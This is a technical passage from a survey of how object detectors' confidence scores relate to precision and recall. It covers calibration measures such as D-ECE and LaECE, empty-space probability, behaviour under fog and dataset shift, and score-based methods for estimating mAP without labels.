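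The mean is not misleading as an estimate of precision here, since the two remaining boxes are correct, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a measure of how much of the scene the detector has found.

The mean is also the same whichever four objects are missing. Ceccarelli and Montecchi argue that a car on a collision course should count for more than one driving away. They propose a safety-weighted recall, which gives more weight to objects that are close to the vehicle or soon will be. Like ordinary recall, it requires the ground truth.

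An experiment by Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024) in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* suggests that the survivor effect also matters in practice. They measured the Pearson correlation between each image's mean confidence and its average precision for four detectors of the DETR family. This correlation is 1 if the two rise together along a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

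| Boxes included in the mean | COCO photographs | Foggy street scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.3 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.20 to 0.26 |
| The matching box for each real object, whatever its score | 0.50 to 0.67 | 0.56 to 0.66 |

Park and colleagues needed the ground truth to choose the boxes in the second row, so a deployed system cannot calculate that mean. But the row shows that the scores still contained useful information in fog, and that counting only the boxes above 0.3 discarded much of it. Missed objects may not explain the whole difference, because choosing boxes by the ground truth also removes false positives and duplicates.

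Common measures of calibration ignore missed objects too. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions with similar scores, takes the gap between the mean score and the share of correct predictions in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Missed objects aren't in any group. When Park and colleagues varied the threshold, the detection versions of ECE were lowest at thresholds near 1, where almost no boxes remain. A developer who chose the threshold by this measure would therefore get a well-calibrated detector that misses almost every object.

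Their alternative, object-level calibration error, averages the class probabilities of all boxes that sufficiently overlap a real object, then takes the squared distance between that average and the correct answer. With a single class, a car with one box at 0.9 has an error of 0.01. A second box at 0.1 lowers the average to 0.5 and raises the error to 0.25, and a car without a box has an error of 1. The total error was lowest at a threshold of about 0.3 for a detector called Cal-DETR and about 0.5 for UP-DETR. A false box on an empty road does not affect this measure, because it overlaps no object.

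### Adding up the low scores

The boxes below the operating threshold offer a partial remedy. If their scores are calibrated too, the sum of those scores is the expected number of further objects that these boxes would find. This gives

estimated recall = (sum of scores at or above t) / (sum of all scores)

Suppose that in dense fog the detector also produces three boxes scored 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10. The scores above the threshold sum to 1.80 and those below it sum to 0.80, so the estimate is 2.6 objects and a recall of 0.69. This estimate is closer to the truth than assuming that the detector found everything, but there are actually six objects and the recall is 0.33.

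The remaining objects have no box at any score, so they add nothing to either sum. Lowering the threshold or improving the calibration of the existing boxes doesn't change this.

Summing the scores of every candidate would count the same object many times. RetinaNet's 100,000 anchors, for instance, cover the whole image, and several anchors cover each object. Small errors would also add up. If each anchor's score were too high by 0.001, the total would be too high by 100 objects.

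DETR has only 100 slots, but their low scores are hard to interpret. Park and colleagues found that training tends to give one slot per object a realistic score and push the other slots' scores towards zero, even when their boxes fit the object well. A low score can therefore mean either that the detector is unsure about the object or that the box is a duplicate on an obvious object.

The training loss of DETR also gives less weight to the answer "no object", typically a factor w of 0.1. Park and colleagues derive the object score that minimises the expected loss for a slot with a probability P of being matched to an object:

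ideal score = P / (P + w × (1 − P))

If ten slots each have a 1% chance of a match, they match 0.1 objects on average. With w = 0.1, however, even ideal training would give each slot a score of about 0.09, for a total of 0.92. These low scores would therefore be uncalibrated, and their sum would exceed the expected number of matched objects by about 0.8.

### No probability for empty space

To estimate recall, a system would need to know how likely it is that an object is present where the detector has returned no box. Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025) argue in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* that ordinary detectors do not provide this probability. During training, everything outside the annotated boxes counts as background, but the detector does not output the probability that a given stretch of road is free, which an automated car needs when it plans a path.

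Their own model predicts an intensity for every pixel, which describes how densely object centres are expected there. Adding up the intensity over a region A, with each pixel weighted by its area, gives Λ(A), the expected number of centres in the region. The model assumes a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, so

P(no centre in A) = e^(−Λ(A))

With Λ = 0.05, the region has a 95% probability of being free. A region twice as large with the same intensity has Λ = 0.1 and a 90% probability of being free. Riedlinger and colleagues call the model a conditional marked Poisson point process. "Conditional" means that the intensity depends on the image, and "marked" means that each centre also has a box size and a class.

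The part of the training loss that concerns the intensity λ is

Λ(whole image) − Σ log λ(centre of object i)

The first term penalises intensity everywhere, including on empty road, and the second rewards it at the annotated centres. For the whole image, Λ is the expected number of objects, the quantity missing from the recall formula. Riedlinger and colleagues use Λ to decide how many boxes to output. In principle, a monitor could also estimate recall by dividing the expected number of true positives by Λ, but they don't test this.

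For comparison, they derived a probability of empty space from two ordinary detectors, Faster R-CNN and CenterNet. They treated the object scores like pixel probabilities, which are multiplied across a region. The tests used random rectangles of a fixed size in street scenes from Cityscapes, a dataset recorded in German cities. These are the results for rectangles of 1,000 pixels:

| Method | ECE |
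|---|---|
| Both ordinary detectors, uncalibrated | 0.9915 |
| The same after temperature scaling | 0.5435 |
| The same after Platt scaling | 0.0023 |
| Point process, "free" means no object centre | 0.0018 to 0.0029 |
| Point process, "free" means no overlap with a box | 0.0737 to 0.1050 |

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both use labelled data to adjust scores. The excellent result for Platt scaling held only at the region size used to fit it. At other sizes, the error was about as large as it was without calibration.

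This failure comes from multiplying the pixel probabilities. If every pixel is free with a probability of 0.999, the product is 0.37 for 1,000 pixels and 0.14 for 2,000. On an open road, doubling such a small region hardly changes the real chance that it is free, so a correction fitted to one region size is wrong for another.

Riedlinger and colleagues explain that the products greatly underestimate how often regions are free, so an ECE of 0.9915 means that the calculated probabilities were close to zero while about 99% of the regions were free. It doesn't mean that the detectors' box scores are wrong by 99 percentage points. A method that gave every region a probability of 99% would have a very low ECE without distinguishing one region from another, and the result after Platt scaling may reflect little more than that. The same objection applies to the low ECE figures for the point process,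 but its calibration plot stays fairly close to the ideal line over the whole range of probabilities, which a method with a constant answer could not achieve.

For driving, the last row of the table is more relevant than the one above it, because a rectangle on the front of a lorry may contain no object centre but is still not free. By the last row's stricter definition, the point process is much less well calibrated.

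The model also detects objects less accurately. Its three versions reached 49% to 55% mAP on Cityscapes, compared with 59% for Faster R-CNN and 57% for CenterNet. The tests used validation images from the same datasets as the training images, so they don't show whether the intensity would remain calibrated in unfamiliar fog. If the network fails to pick up a pedestrian, the intensity might not reflect that pedestrian either.

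### Loose boxes and duplicates

The mean can also hide problems with objects the detector has found. Scores calibrated at an IoU threshold of 0.5 still allow inaccurate boxes, such as one that covers only the upper half of a pedestrian. A system that estimates distance from box height would then estimate twice the pedestrian's true distance.

For this reason, researchers have defined detector calibration in different ways. Park and colleagues describe D-ECE, which compares scores with precision at a fixed IoU threshold, and LaECE, which compares them with precision multiplied by IoU. Suppose ten boxes score 0.8, and the eight that are correct have an average IoU of 0.7. The gap is zero under D-ECE and 0.8 − 0.56 = 0.24 under LaECE.

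Duplicate boxes cause a different error. If two boxes on the same car each score 0.9, the mean is 0.90, but only one box can count as correct and the precision is 0.5. Adding the scores to estimate the number of cars gives 1.8 where there is one. The scores can't both be right for this image, because the two boxes' chances of being the correct match can't add up to more than 1.

A detector can still be calibrated over a dataset that contains such pairs. Suppose it scores 100 detections at 0.9, of which 20 form ten duplicate pairs and 80 are single boxes. If one box in each pair and all the single boxes are correct, 90 of the 100 detections are correct, and the detector is perfectly calibrated at this score. But in every frame that contains only one of these pairs, half the boxes are correct, so the mean score is 40 percentage points too high.

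## Why are the scores too high, and what do new conditions do to them?

Mean confidence would be a fair estimate of precision if scores were perfectly calibrated, but real detectors' scores rarely are. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2021), a set of slides on calibration, describes modern neural networks as overconfident and object detectors as poorly calibrated. Whether the scores are too high or too low, and by how much, depends on the detector, the operating threshold and the definition of a correct box.

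### Measuring the gap

A reliability diagram compares a detector's confidence scores with how often its detections are correct. An evaluator runs the detector on labelled images, sorts the detections into bins by score (0.5 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.7 and so on) and plots the share of correct detections in each bin against the mean score. If the detector is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points fall below the diagonal where the detector is right less often than its scores suggest (overconfidence) and above it where the detector is right more often (underconfidence).

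The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

D-ECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ / N) × | mean scoreⱼ − precisionⱼ |

Here nⱼ is the number of detections in bin j and N is the total. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, introduced a localisation-aware version, LaECE, which also takes the fit of the boxes into account:

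LaECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ / N) × | mean scoreⱼ − precisionⱼ × mean IoUⱼ |

The mean IoU covers only the true positives in the bin. Oksuz and colleagues use 25 bins to calculate LaECE for each class, then average across classes so that a common class such as "car" does not dominate.

The following example has one class and two bins.

| | High scores | Middling scores |
|---|---|---|
| Detections | 60 | 40 |
| Mean score | 0.90 | 0.60 |
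| Correct detections | 48 | 18 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Mean IoU of correct boxes | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Precision × mean IoU | 0.68 | 0.315 |

D-ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12

LaECE = 0.6 × 0.22 + 0.4 × 0.285 = 0.25

Researchers usually report these values as percentages, here 12% and 25%.

The mean confidence of all 100 detections is 0.78 and their precision is 0.66, so the mean is 12 percentage points too high. This gap equals the D-ECE because both bins are overconfident. If 30 of the 40 detections with middling scores were correct instead of 18, that bin would be underconfident by 0.15 and the D-ECE would still be 0.12, but overall precision would be 0.78, equal to the mean confidence.

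D-ECE is therefore an upper bound on the error of the mean score over the whole dataset, provided that both are calculated from the same detections. It doesn't show whether the scores are too high. To find that out, a developer needs the reliability diagram or the signed difference between the mean score and precision.

Under LaECE, a stricter measure, a detector whose scores exactly match its precision is still overconfident unless every correct box fits perfectly. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) adjusted the scores of Deformable DETR to match its precision, which lowered D-ECE from 12.8% to 0.9% but raised LaECE from 13.2% to 16.3%.

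The result also depends on the minimum IoU for a box to count as correct. Oksuz and colleagues set it at 0.10, while Kuzucu and colleagues propose LaECE₀, which has no minimum. LaECE₀ compares the mean score in each bin with the mean IoU of the boxes in that bin, counting a box that matches no object as 0. In one of their examples, two boxes on cars have IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48. With a minimum of 0.5, the ideal scores for D-ECE are 1 and 0. For LaECE₀ they are 0.74 and 0.48, so the second box still indicates that there is probably a car.

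Averaging D-ECE over several IoU limits, as COCO does with mAP, can make the result meaningless. For example, a single box with an IoU of 0.6 and a score of s is correct at a limit of 0.5, where its error is 1 − s, but wrong at 0.75, where its error is s. The average of the two errors is 0.5 whatever the score is.

### Every threshold gives a different answer

All of these measures cover only the boxes that the evaluator keeps. Kuzucu and colleagues compared five detectors on COCO at a range of confidence thresholds. A two-stage detector called RS R-CNN had the worst D-ECE of the five at 0.3, which many studies use, and the best at 0.7. The ranking of two calibration methods for Deformable DETR also reversed. Cal-DETR, which changes the training, was better than temperature scaling at 0.3 and worse at all other thresholds. A ranking at one threshold therefore doesn't show which detector is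 better calibrated in general.

The same threshold keeps very different sets of boxes from different detectors. Oksuz and colleagues found that the best threshold on COCO was around 0.3 for ATSS, a one-stage detector, and around 0.7 for Faster R-CNN. At these thresholds, each returned about six boxes per image, close to the average of 7.3 real objects. At a shared threshold of 0.5, ATSS returned two boxes per image and Faster R-CNN more than seven. A comparison at 0.5 would therefore be between ATSS's few most confident detections and nearly all of Faster R-CNN's useful ones.

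Very low thresholds can also make the calibration error misleadingly low. Oksuz and colleagues added dummy boxes that were one pixel in size and had a score of 0. These boxes are always wrong, so their scores are perfectly calibrated. When they filled every image up to 500 boxes in this way, the LaECE of Faster R-CNN fell from 15.1% to 0.9%, but its mAP did not change.

Both groups therefore give each detector its own thresholds, one per class, which they choose on labelled validation images. They look for the lowest localisation-recall-precision (LRP) error. In the version without a minimum IoU, it is

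LRP = (FP + FN + Σ (1 − IoU of each matched box)) / (FP + FN + TP)

For example, in the four-car street image from the beginning, the box on car 2 has an IoU of 0.40 and now counts as a loose match.

| Threshold | Matched boxes | False positives | Missed cars | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 0.85 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.70 |

The best threshold is 0.7, because it removes the shadow and keeps all three boxes that are on cars.

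Even a sensible change of threshold can raise one measure of calibration error and lower another. When Kuzucu and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold of 0.3 with the LRP thresholds, Deformable DETR's D-ECE rose from 12.8% to 15.0%, while its LaECE fell from 13.2% to 12.1%. Anyone who relies on mean confidence should therefore measure its error at the deployed system's threshold.

### Why training produces scores that are too high

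Most detectors train on hard targets, which are 1 for an object and 0 for background. These targets would do no harm if the network had to give similar candidates the same score. If 80 out of 100 such candidates were real objects, the usual loss would be lowest at a score of 0.8. But a large network can learn to tell its training examples apart, even by irrelevant details, and then push each score towards its own target. These details don't help on new images, so the network is right less often but still gives high scores.

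**Training beyond the point where accuracy stops improving.** Once the network assigns a candidate the right class, training can still lower the loss by raising the score. With a sigmoid, increasing the raw output from 2.2 to 4.6 raises the score from 0.90 to 0.99 and cuts the loss from 0.11 to 0.01 without changing the decision.

Oksuz and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN for 12 passes through the training images and then for 36. On photographs from a different dataset, mAP rose only from 24.8% to 25.5%, while LaECE, measured after a linear correction to the scores in both cases, rose from 16.4% to 18.7%.

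Longer training doesn't always have this effect. Kuzucu and colleagues point out that other researchers had trained Deformable DETR on Cityscapes for only 50 passes, although the dataset has just 3,000 training images. With 200 passes and larger images, mAP rose from 26.8% to 36.1% and D-ECE fell from 13.8% to 2.9%. Here accuracy had plenty of room to improve. (Because they changed the image size as well, the result doesn't show how much the longer training contributed.)

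Scores can be too high because a class score is used as the score for the whole detection, which also depends on how well the box fits the object. Suppose a detector gives a group of boxes a score of 0.95, and 95% of them are on an object of the right class. The score is exactly right for the class. If 90% of those boxes reach an IoU of 0.5, the precision is 0.86, so the score is about 10 percentage points too high for the whole detection. LaECE compares the score with precision times the mean IoU of the correct boxes. If that mean is 0.8, the product is 0.68 and the score is 27 points too high.

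The results of Oksuz and colleagues partly fit this explanation. On the same unfamiliar photographs, Faster R-CNN, whose score covers only the class, had an LaECE of 43.3%. ATSS, which multiplies the class score by an estimate of box quality, had an LaECE of 15.7%. But Deformable DETR reached 15.9% without such an estimate, so there must be other reasons too.

An artificial mix of training examples can raise scores. Object regions make up a fixed quarter of Girshick's training batches, and DETR's loss can have a similar effect because it gives less weight to "no object". Park and colleagues derived a formula for DETR in which a slot with a 50% chance of being matched to an object has an ideal score of 0.91 when "no object" has a weight of 0.1. This weighting might partly explain why UP-DETR, another detector in the DETR family, was strongly overconfident in the tests of Kuzucu and colleagues.

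The operating threshold also widens the gap between mean confidence and precision. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) describes an image classifier whose scores are too close to 0 and 1. Suppose a detector has the same fault, so that 85 of 100 candidates scored 0.95 are correct, and 15 of 100 scored 0.05 are correct. The mean of all 200 scores is 0.50, which equals the share of correct candidates. But the threshold removes the low scores, leaving a mean confidence of 0.95 and a precision of 0.85.

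### Box size and position

Two boxes with the same score can have different chances of being correct. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (Gilg, Teepe and colleagues, 2021) credits Küppers and colleagues with discovering that this chance also depends on the predicted box's size and position. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) lists position and shape among the factors researchers have studied.

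As in the earlier example of clear and foggy images, such errors can cancel out over a whole dataset. Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.6 to equal numbers of large and small boxes, and 80% of the large ones but only 40% of the small ones are correct. Its scores look perfectly calibrated because 60% of the boxes are correct overall. But on a street where all the pedestrians are far away, and their boxes are therefore small, the mean confidence would be 0.60 and the precision 0.40.

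Gilg and colleagues prove that such a bias also lowers the expected average precision. For detections in order of their scores, with probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on of being correct, and G real objects, they derive

expected AP = (1/G) × Σᵢ Pᵢ × (1 + P₁ + … + Pᵢ₋₁) / i

This assumes that the detections succeed or fail independently. The sum is largest when the detections are ranked from highest to lowest true probability. For example, in an image with two objects, a small box might score 0.65 and have a 40% chance of being correct, while a large box scores 0.60 and has an 80% chance. Ranking them by score puts the small box first and gives an expected AP of 0.48, whereas putting the large box first would give 0.58.

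To test this on a real detector, Gilg and colleagues divided CenterNet's COCO detections in each class into three groups by box size. They used 60% of the validation images to estimate how often the detections in each group were correct at each score, then replaced the scores on the other 40% with these estimates. Their first attempt lowered mAP from 40.1% to 35.7% because it gave all boxes in a bin the same score, which destroyed their ranking. A refined version that kept the ranking within each size group raised mAP to 40.4%.

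Across all the detectors tested, the gain was at most 0.6 points of mAP. The bias may affect mean confidence more, because the mean depends on the scores themselves, while mAP depends only on their order. For example, CenterNet scored no small "person" box above 0.86, so an image showing only distant people could not reach a mean of 0.90, however well the detector performed.

### Which detectors are overconfident, and which are not

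Some training methods, such as RetinaNet's focal loss, make scores too low. If 90% of a group of candidates are real objects, the ordinary loss is lowest at a score of 0.90, but the focal loss with γ = 2 and no additional class weight is lowest at about 0.69. If only 10% are real, the focal loss is lowest at about 0.31 instead of 0.10. The focal loss therefore pulls scores towards 0.5, and detections above a threshold of 0.5 are more reliable than their scores indicate. Multiplying the class score by a quality estimate, as ATSS does, lowers the score further.

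Oksuz and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN and ATSS on driving images from the nuImages dataset and tested them on another dataset, BDD100K. Reliability diagrams showed that Faster R-CNN was overconfident and ATSS was underconfident. Their LaECE values, 26.5% and 16.8%, do not show whether a detector is overconfident or underconfident.

So "detectors are overconfident" holds for the following cases:

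- Faster R-CNN, in the tests of Oksuz and colleagues.
- UP-DETR, in the tests of Kuzucu and colleagues, who also describe RS R-CNN as more overconfident than ATSS and Deformable DETR.
- Detectors that locate objects in three dimensions around a vehicle. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found them overconfident on nuScenes, a driving dataset, and an ensemble of several networks did not solve the problem.

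For many other detectors, the published figures show only the size of the gap. Kuzucu and colleagues measured 14 detectors on COCO, each at its own LRP thresholds. These are some of the results before any correction of the scores:

| Detector | LaECE₀ | LRP error |
|---|---|---|
| UP-DETR | 34.4% | 55.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 27.0% | 60.4% |
| ATSS | 19.1% | 59.5% |
| Deformable DETR | 12.7% | 57.3% |
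| GLIP | 13.0% | 49.0% |
| Grounding DINO | 13.8% | 46.9% |
| EVA | 17.4% | 41.2% |
| Co-DETR | 10.8% | 41.5% |

A more accurate detector doesn't necessarily have more trustworthy scores. GLIP and Grounding DINO, open-vocabulary detectors that look for whatever objects a user names in words, make far fewer errors than Deformable DETR but are no better calibrated. EVA and Co-DETR are almost equally accurate, yet their calibration errors differ by more than six percentage points.

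These figures are from 2024 and come from photographs similar to those most of the detectors were trained on. They don't show how well the scores of open-vocabulary detectors hold up in fog or in an unfamiliar city.

### Why a network can be confident about unfamiliar images

The network calculates raw numbers from the features it finds in an image, and the softmax or sigmoid turns any raw numbers into scores between 0 and 1, so a confidence score does not measure how familiar the image is. The scores obey the rules of probability, but *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* stresses that this doesn't make them calibrated, and that a change in conditions can undo a model's calibration.

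In the example at the beginning, raw numbers of 3 for car, 1 for cyclist and 0 for background gave a car score of 0.84. If a new camera with stronger contrast doubled these numbers, the score would be 0.98. If haze halved them, it would be 0.63. The score would be the same in each case whether or not the detector was still right as often as before.

The features can also be misleading. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), a study of image models in general, attributes confident errors under new conditions to accidental, noisy patterns that the models rely on. Its method filters out some of the fine detail in images during training, on the assumption that distribution shift mainly changes this detail.

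Oksuz and colleagues note that a detector trains on both objects and background, and that background regions can outnumber object regions by about 1,000 to one. They argue that this keeps the detector from becoming extremely overconfident about things it has never seen. In their tests, scores fell as image corruption became more severe. But a Faster R-CNN trained on driving scenes still reported a vehicle with a score of 0.84 in one image that contained none of its classes.

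### What happened in tests under new conditions

Oksuz and colleagues tested detectors on images from new datasets, then on corrupted versions of those images. They trained some detectors on COCO and tested them on 45,000 images from Objects365, another collection of everyday photographs. They trained others on nuImages and tested them on 45,000 images from BDD100K, which come from other cities and cameras and include night and bad weather. They then added one of 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur or fog, to each test image at three strengths.

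Their "in-distribution" test sets are the uncorrupted images from Objects365 and BDD100K, so these already contain a distribution shift. A fairer baseline is the validation set that comes from the same source as the training images:

| Detector and test | mAP, familiar | mAP, new | LaECE, familiar | LaECE, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO to Objects365 | 39.9% | 27.0% | 26.1% | 43.3% |
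| ATSS, COCO to Objects365 | 42.8% | 28.8% | 18.3% | 15.7% |
| Faster R-CNN, nuImages to BDD100K | 55.0% | 23.2% | 23.5% | 26.5% |

All three lost a large part of their mAP, but only one became much worse calibrated. The largest loss of mAP was on the driving images, where LaECE rose by only three percentage points. LaECE improved for ATSS, possibly because its scores had been too low and the drop in precision brought precision closer to them.

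Part of the error in such tests can come from the annotations. In nuImages, the box around a bicycle includes its rider, while BDD100K has separate boxes for the two. Oksuz and colleagues merged the separate boxes before the test. Otherwise, a detector that had learned to include the rider would have appeared to place its boxes badly, and its scores would have looked too high.

Kuzucu and colleagues provide the cleaner comparison, because their familiar test images come from the same source as the training images. They also include Foggy Cityscapes, which consists of Cityscapes images with simulated fog. These are the results for Deformable DETR with unchanged scores:

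| Trained on | Tested on | LaECE₀ | LRP error |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | COCO | 12.7% | 57.3% |
| COCO | corrupted COCO | 14.6% | 71.5% |
| COCO | Objects365 | 16.4% | 72.0% |
| Cityscapes | Cityscapes | 20.3% | 57.2% |
| Cityscapes | corrupted Cityscapes | 21.4% | 80.2% |
| Cityscapes | Foggy Cityscapes | 18.5% | 69.4% |

Detection became much worse in every new condition, with the LRP error rising by 12 to 23 percentage points. The calibration error fell slightly in fog and rose by less than four points in the other conditions, so a developer who monitored only calibration would have missed the harm that fog did to detection.

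New conditions can also change the mix of objects. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of detection in new environments, gives the example of one city having more pedestrians than another. Such a change can alter the error in mean confidence even if the error for each class stays the same. Suppose a detector's pedestrian scores are 0.15 too high and its car scores are 0.05 too low. On a street with one pedestrian detection for every three car detections, the errors cancel out. In front of a school where all the detections are pedestrians, mean confidence is 0.15 too high.

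### Wrong boxes and missing boxes

New conditions can harm a detector in two ways, only one of which is a calibration error. Suppose a detector returns 80 boxes with a mean score of 0.85 on a set of images containing 100 objects, and 68 of the boxes are correct. Its precision is 0.85 and its recall is 0.68.

The mean score can stay at 0.85 while precision or recall falls. In a city with unfamiliar advertising posters, the detector might again return 80 boxes, of which only 52 are correct. Precision has fallen to 0.65, so the mean score is now 20 percentage points too high. In fog, the detector might return 40 boxes, of which 34 are correct. Precision still matches the mean score, but recall has halved to 0.34.

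The results of Oksuz and colleagues show both patterns. They report the following figures for Faster R-CNN, using thresholds chosen on familiar images and counting a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.10.

| Test images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Objects365 | 52% | 48% |
| Objects365, corrupted | 48% | 28% |
| BDD100K | 87% | 42% |
| BDD100K, corrupted | 88% | 25% |

On the driving images, corruption reduced recall from 42% to 25% and left precision almost unchanged. Even an exact estimate of precision would not have registered the loss. On the everyday photographs, precision fell as well, but by much less than recall. (The system refused to process about 6% of the uncorrupted images, and all objects in them count as missed, so the detector's own recall was slightly higher.)

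*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) draws the same conclusion from both groups' work: a shift in conditions harms a detector at its operating threshold mainly by making it miss objects, and correcting the scores can repair confidence while accuracy still falls. The evidence that missed objects are the main harm comes from only one kind of driving test, and the test's low IoU limit makes precision look better than it would at 0.5.

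The choice of threshold contributes to these misses. At the threshold with the lowest LRP error, the shares of wrong boxes and missed objects are normally similar. On BDD100K, 13% of boxes were wrong and 58% of objects were missed. This suggests that the thresholds from nuImages were too high for the new images and that lower ones would have recovered some objects. Oksuz and colleagues confirmed that the best thresholds for the two datasets differed, especially for bicycles, but they needed labels for the new images to do so. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* points out that a threshold tuned on familiar images doesn't guarantee any particular miss rate in new conditions.

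Deshmukh and colleagues point out that if an object has no candidate box, neither lowering the threshold nor classifying the existing candidates better can recover it. They therefore treat the recall of the candidate boxes and the calibration of the scores as separate requirements for a detector in a new environment, each with its own tolerance.

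## How close do score-based estimates come to measured performance?

If scores are too high by the same amount everywhere, the regression described earlier still works, because the fitted line corrects for the error. New conditions can change that amount, so researchers have to test the method on datasets not used to fit the line. Yang et al. and Yoo et al. ran the two main tests for object detectors. Both groups hold out one labelled dataset at a time and compare its estimated mAP with its true mAP. If the true mAP is 40%, an estimate of 34% or 46% has an error of 6 points.

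### Box stability

Yang and colleagues compare average confidence and related figures with a score of their own, box stability, which measures how far the boxes move when the network is disturbed:

1. The detector processes the image normally.
2. It processes the image again with dropout, at a rate of 15% for the main RetinaNet detector.
3. An algorithm pairs the boxes from the two passes so that they overlap as much as possible.
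4. The average overlap of the pairs is the score for the image, and the average over all images is the score for the dataset.

Suppose the first pass returns three boxes of 100 by 50 pixels. In the second pass, one box is 5 pixels further right (an IoU of 0.90), another is 20 pixels further right (0.67) and the third is missing. The box stability is the average of the two IoUs, about 0.79. The missing box doesn't lower it, because the number of pairs is limited to the number of boxes in the smaller set. A detector that loses objects when disturbed can therefore still get a high stability score.

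These are the average errors for the vehicle detector, in points of mAP:

| Estimate based on | All ten datasets | DETRAC | The other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 7.60 | 30.95 | 5.01 |
| Entropy score | 5.52 | 16.20 | 4.33 |
| Prediction score | 5.26 | 15.83 | 4.08 |
| ATC | 4.46 | 8.21 | 4.04 |
| Box stability | 2.25 | 1.84 | 2.29 |
| Mean mAP of the other datasets | 4.99 | 8.38 | 4.61 |

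DETRAC consists of footage from traffic cameras. The detector's true mAP on it is 41.1%, so average confidence led to an estimate of either 10% or 72%. (The published errors have no sign.)

Yang and colleagues also tried a variant that uses the same dropout and pairing but measures changes in the scores instead of changes in the boxes. It predicted mAP less well. They suspect overconfidence is the reason, because a score can stay almost the same while its box moves a long way. With a sigmoid, a fall in the raw output from 6 to 4 lowers the score only from 0.998 to 0.982.

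For individual boxes on COCO, the confidence score explained about 49% of the variation in how well a box fitted the real object, and box stability explained 72%. Combining box stability with the prediction score changed the error for vehicles only from 2.25 to 2.24 points.

Box stability had a smaller advantage for pedestrians, with an average error of 3.29 points, compared with 3.42 for the entropy score and 4.13 for average confidence. Much of the error of average confidence came from one dataset, CrowdHuman, where it was off by 17 points. Without CrowdHuman, average confidence would have had a lower error than box stability, 2.50 points against 2.91.

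CrowdHuman is also the dataset the researchers used to train the pedestrian detector, and the detector's mAP there is 33.5%, well above the 26.7% on the next best dataset. When the researchers leave CrowdHuman out of the fit, they probably have to extend the line beyond the range of the remaining data to estimate mAP on it.

Which method has the lower error can also depend on the type of network. Yang and colleagues replaced RetinaNet's convolutional backbone, the part that extracts features from the image, with a transformer called Swin. With Swin, ATC had a lower error for vehicles than box stability (3.44 against 4.69). They suggest that dropout may disturb a transformer less.

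### A guess that ignores the images

The last row of the table is a check that the published comparison doesn't include. Its estimate for each dataset is the mean of the true mAPs on the other nine. For KITTI, a set of driving images, the estimate is 32.7% and the true mAP is 41.2%, an error of 8.5 points.

Over all ten datasets, this guess has a lower average error than average confidence, the entropy score and the prediction score. Its error is lower than that of average confidence even when DETRAC is excluded. The guess does well because the detector's mAP is between 25% and 41% on all ten datasets. The pedestrian results are more spread out, and there the same guess has an error of 5.84 points, higher than that of any tested method.

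Both the guess and the regression need labels for the other datasets. The guess's main weakness is that it stays the same whatever the conditions. The estimated mAP would still be about 34% if mud covered the camera.

A method can be less accurate than the guess and still be useful for ranking datasets. If its estimates were always ten points too high, its average error would be twice that of the guess, but it would rank all ten datasets correctly. For a user who needs the mAP itself, however, average confidence was less accurate than the guess in this test.

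### Using the candidates that NMS removes

Yoo and colleagues take their information from the candidate boxes that NMS discards. Their method, Prediction Consistency and Reliability (PCR), calculates two scores.

**Consistency** concerns the final boxes with low confidence scores. For each final box, the method draws the smallest box that encloses all the candidates overlapping it. It then averages two numbers: the IoU of the final box with the enclosing box, and the closeness of their centres, which is

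closeness = 1 − (distance between the centres) / (half the diagonal of the final box)

The result is multiplied by a weight that is close to 1 if the final box's score is well below 0.5 and close to 0 if it is well above 0.5. The image's consistency is the sum of these products divided by the number of final boxes.

For example, a final box of 100 by 50 pixels centered in an enclosing box of 120 by 60 has an IoU of 0.69 and a closeness of 1, which average to about 0.85. The box adds 0.85 to the sum if its confidence score is 0.2, but almost nothing if the score is 0.9. If an image has four final boxes and only this one has a low score, the image's consistency is 0.21. With two such boxes, it is 0.42.

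High consistency suggests poor detection performance. Yoo and colleagues interpret it as the detector repeatedly placing boxes at a location where there is no object. As the example shows, consistency also rises simply because a larger share of the boxes have low scores.

**Reliability** concerns the final boxes with high scores:

reliability = (weight of the candidates around final boxes scored above 0.5) / (weight of all candidates)

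A high-scoring candidate has a weight near 1 and a low-scoring one a weight near 0.2. Suppose a car with a final score of 0.9 has six high-scoring and four low-scoring candidates, for a total weight of 6.8. A doubtful box with a score of 0.4 has five low-scoring candidates, for a total weight of 1. The reliability is the car's share of the combined weight, 6.8 / 7.8, or 0.87.

The regression then has two inputs:

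mAP = w₀ + w₁ × consistency + w₂ × reliability

### Results on altered and corrupted images

Yoo and colleagues tested RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, each with a convolutional and a transformer backbone. They fitted the lines once to altered images of the kind Yang and colleagues used and once to their own corrupted images. Both times, they tested the lines on unaltered images from the held-out dataset. The table shows the average error over the four detectors, with the guess from the previous test recalculated for them.

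| Estimate based on | Vehicles: altered | Vehicles: corrupted | Vehicles: both | Pedestrians: altered | Pedestrians: corrupted | Pedestrians: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 7.6 | 11.0 | 9.27 | 5.1 | 7.0 | 6.03 |
| Box stability | 4.9 | 9.0 | 6.94 | 4.1 | 8.3 | 6.22 |
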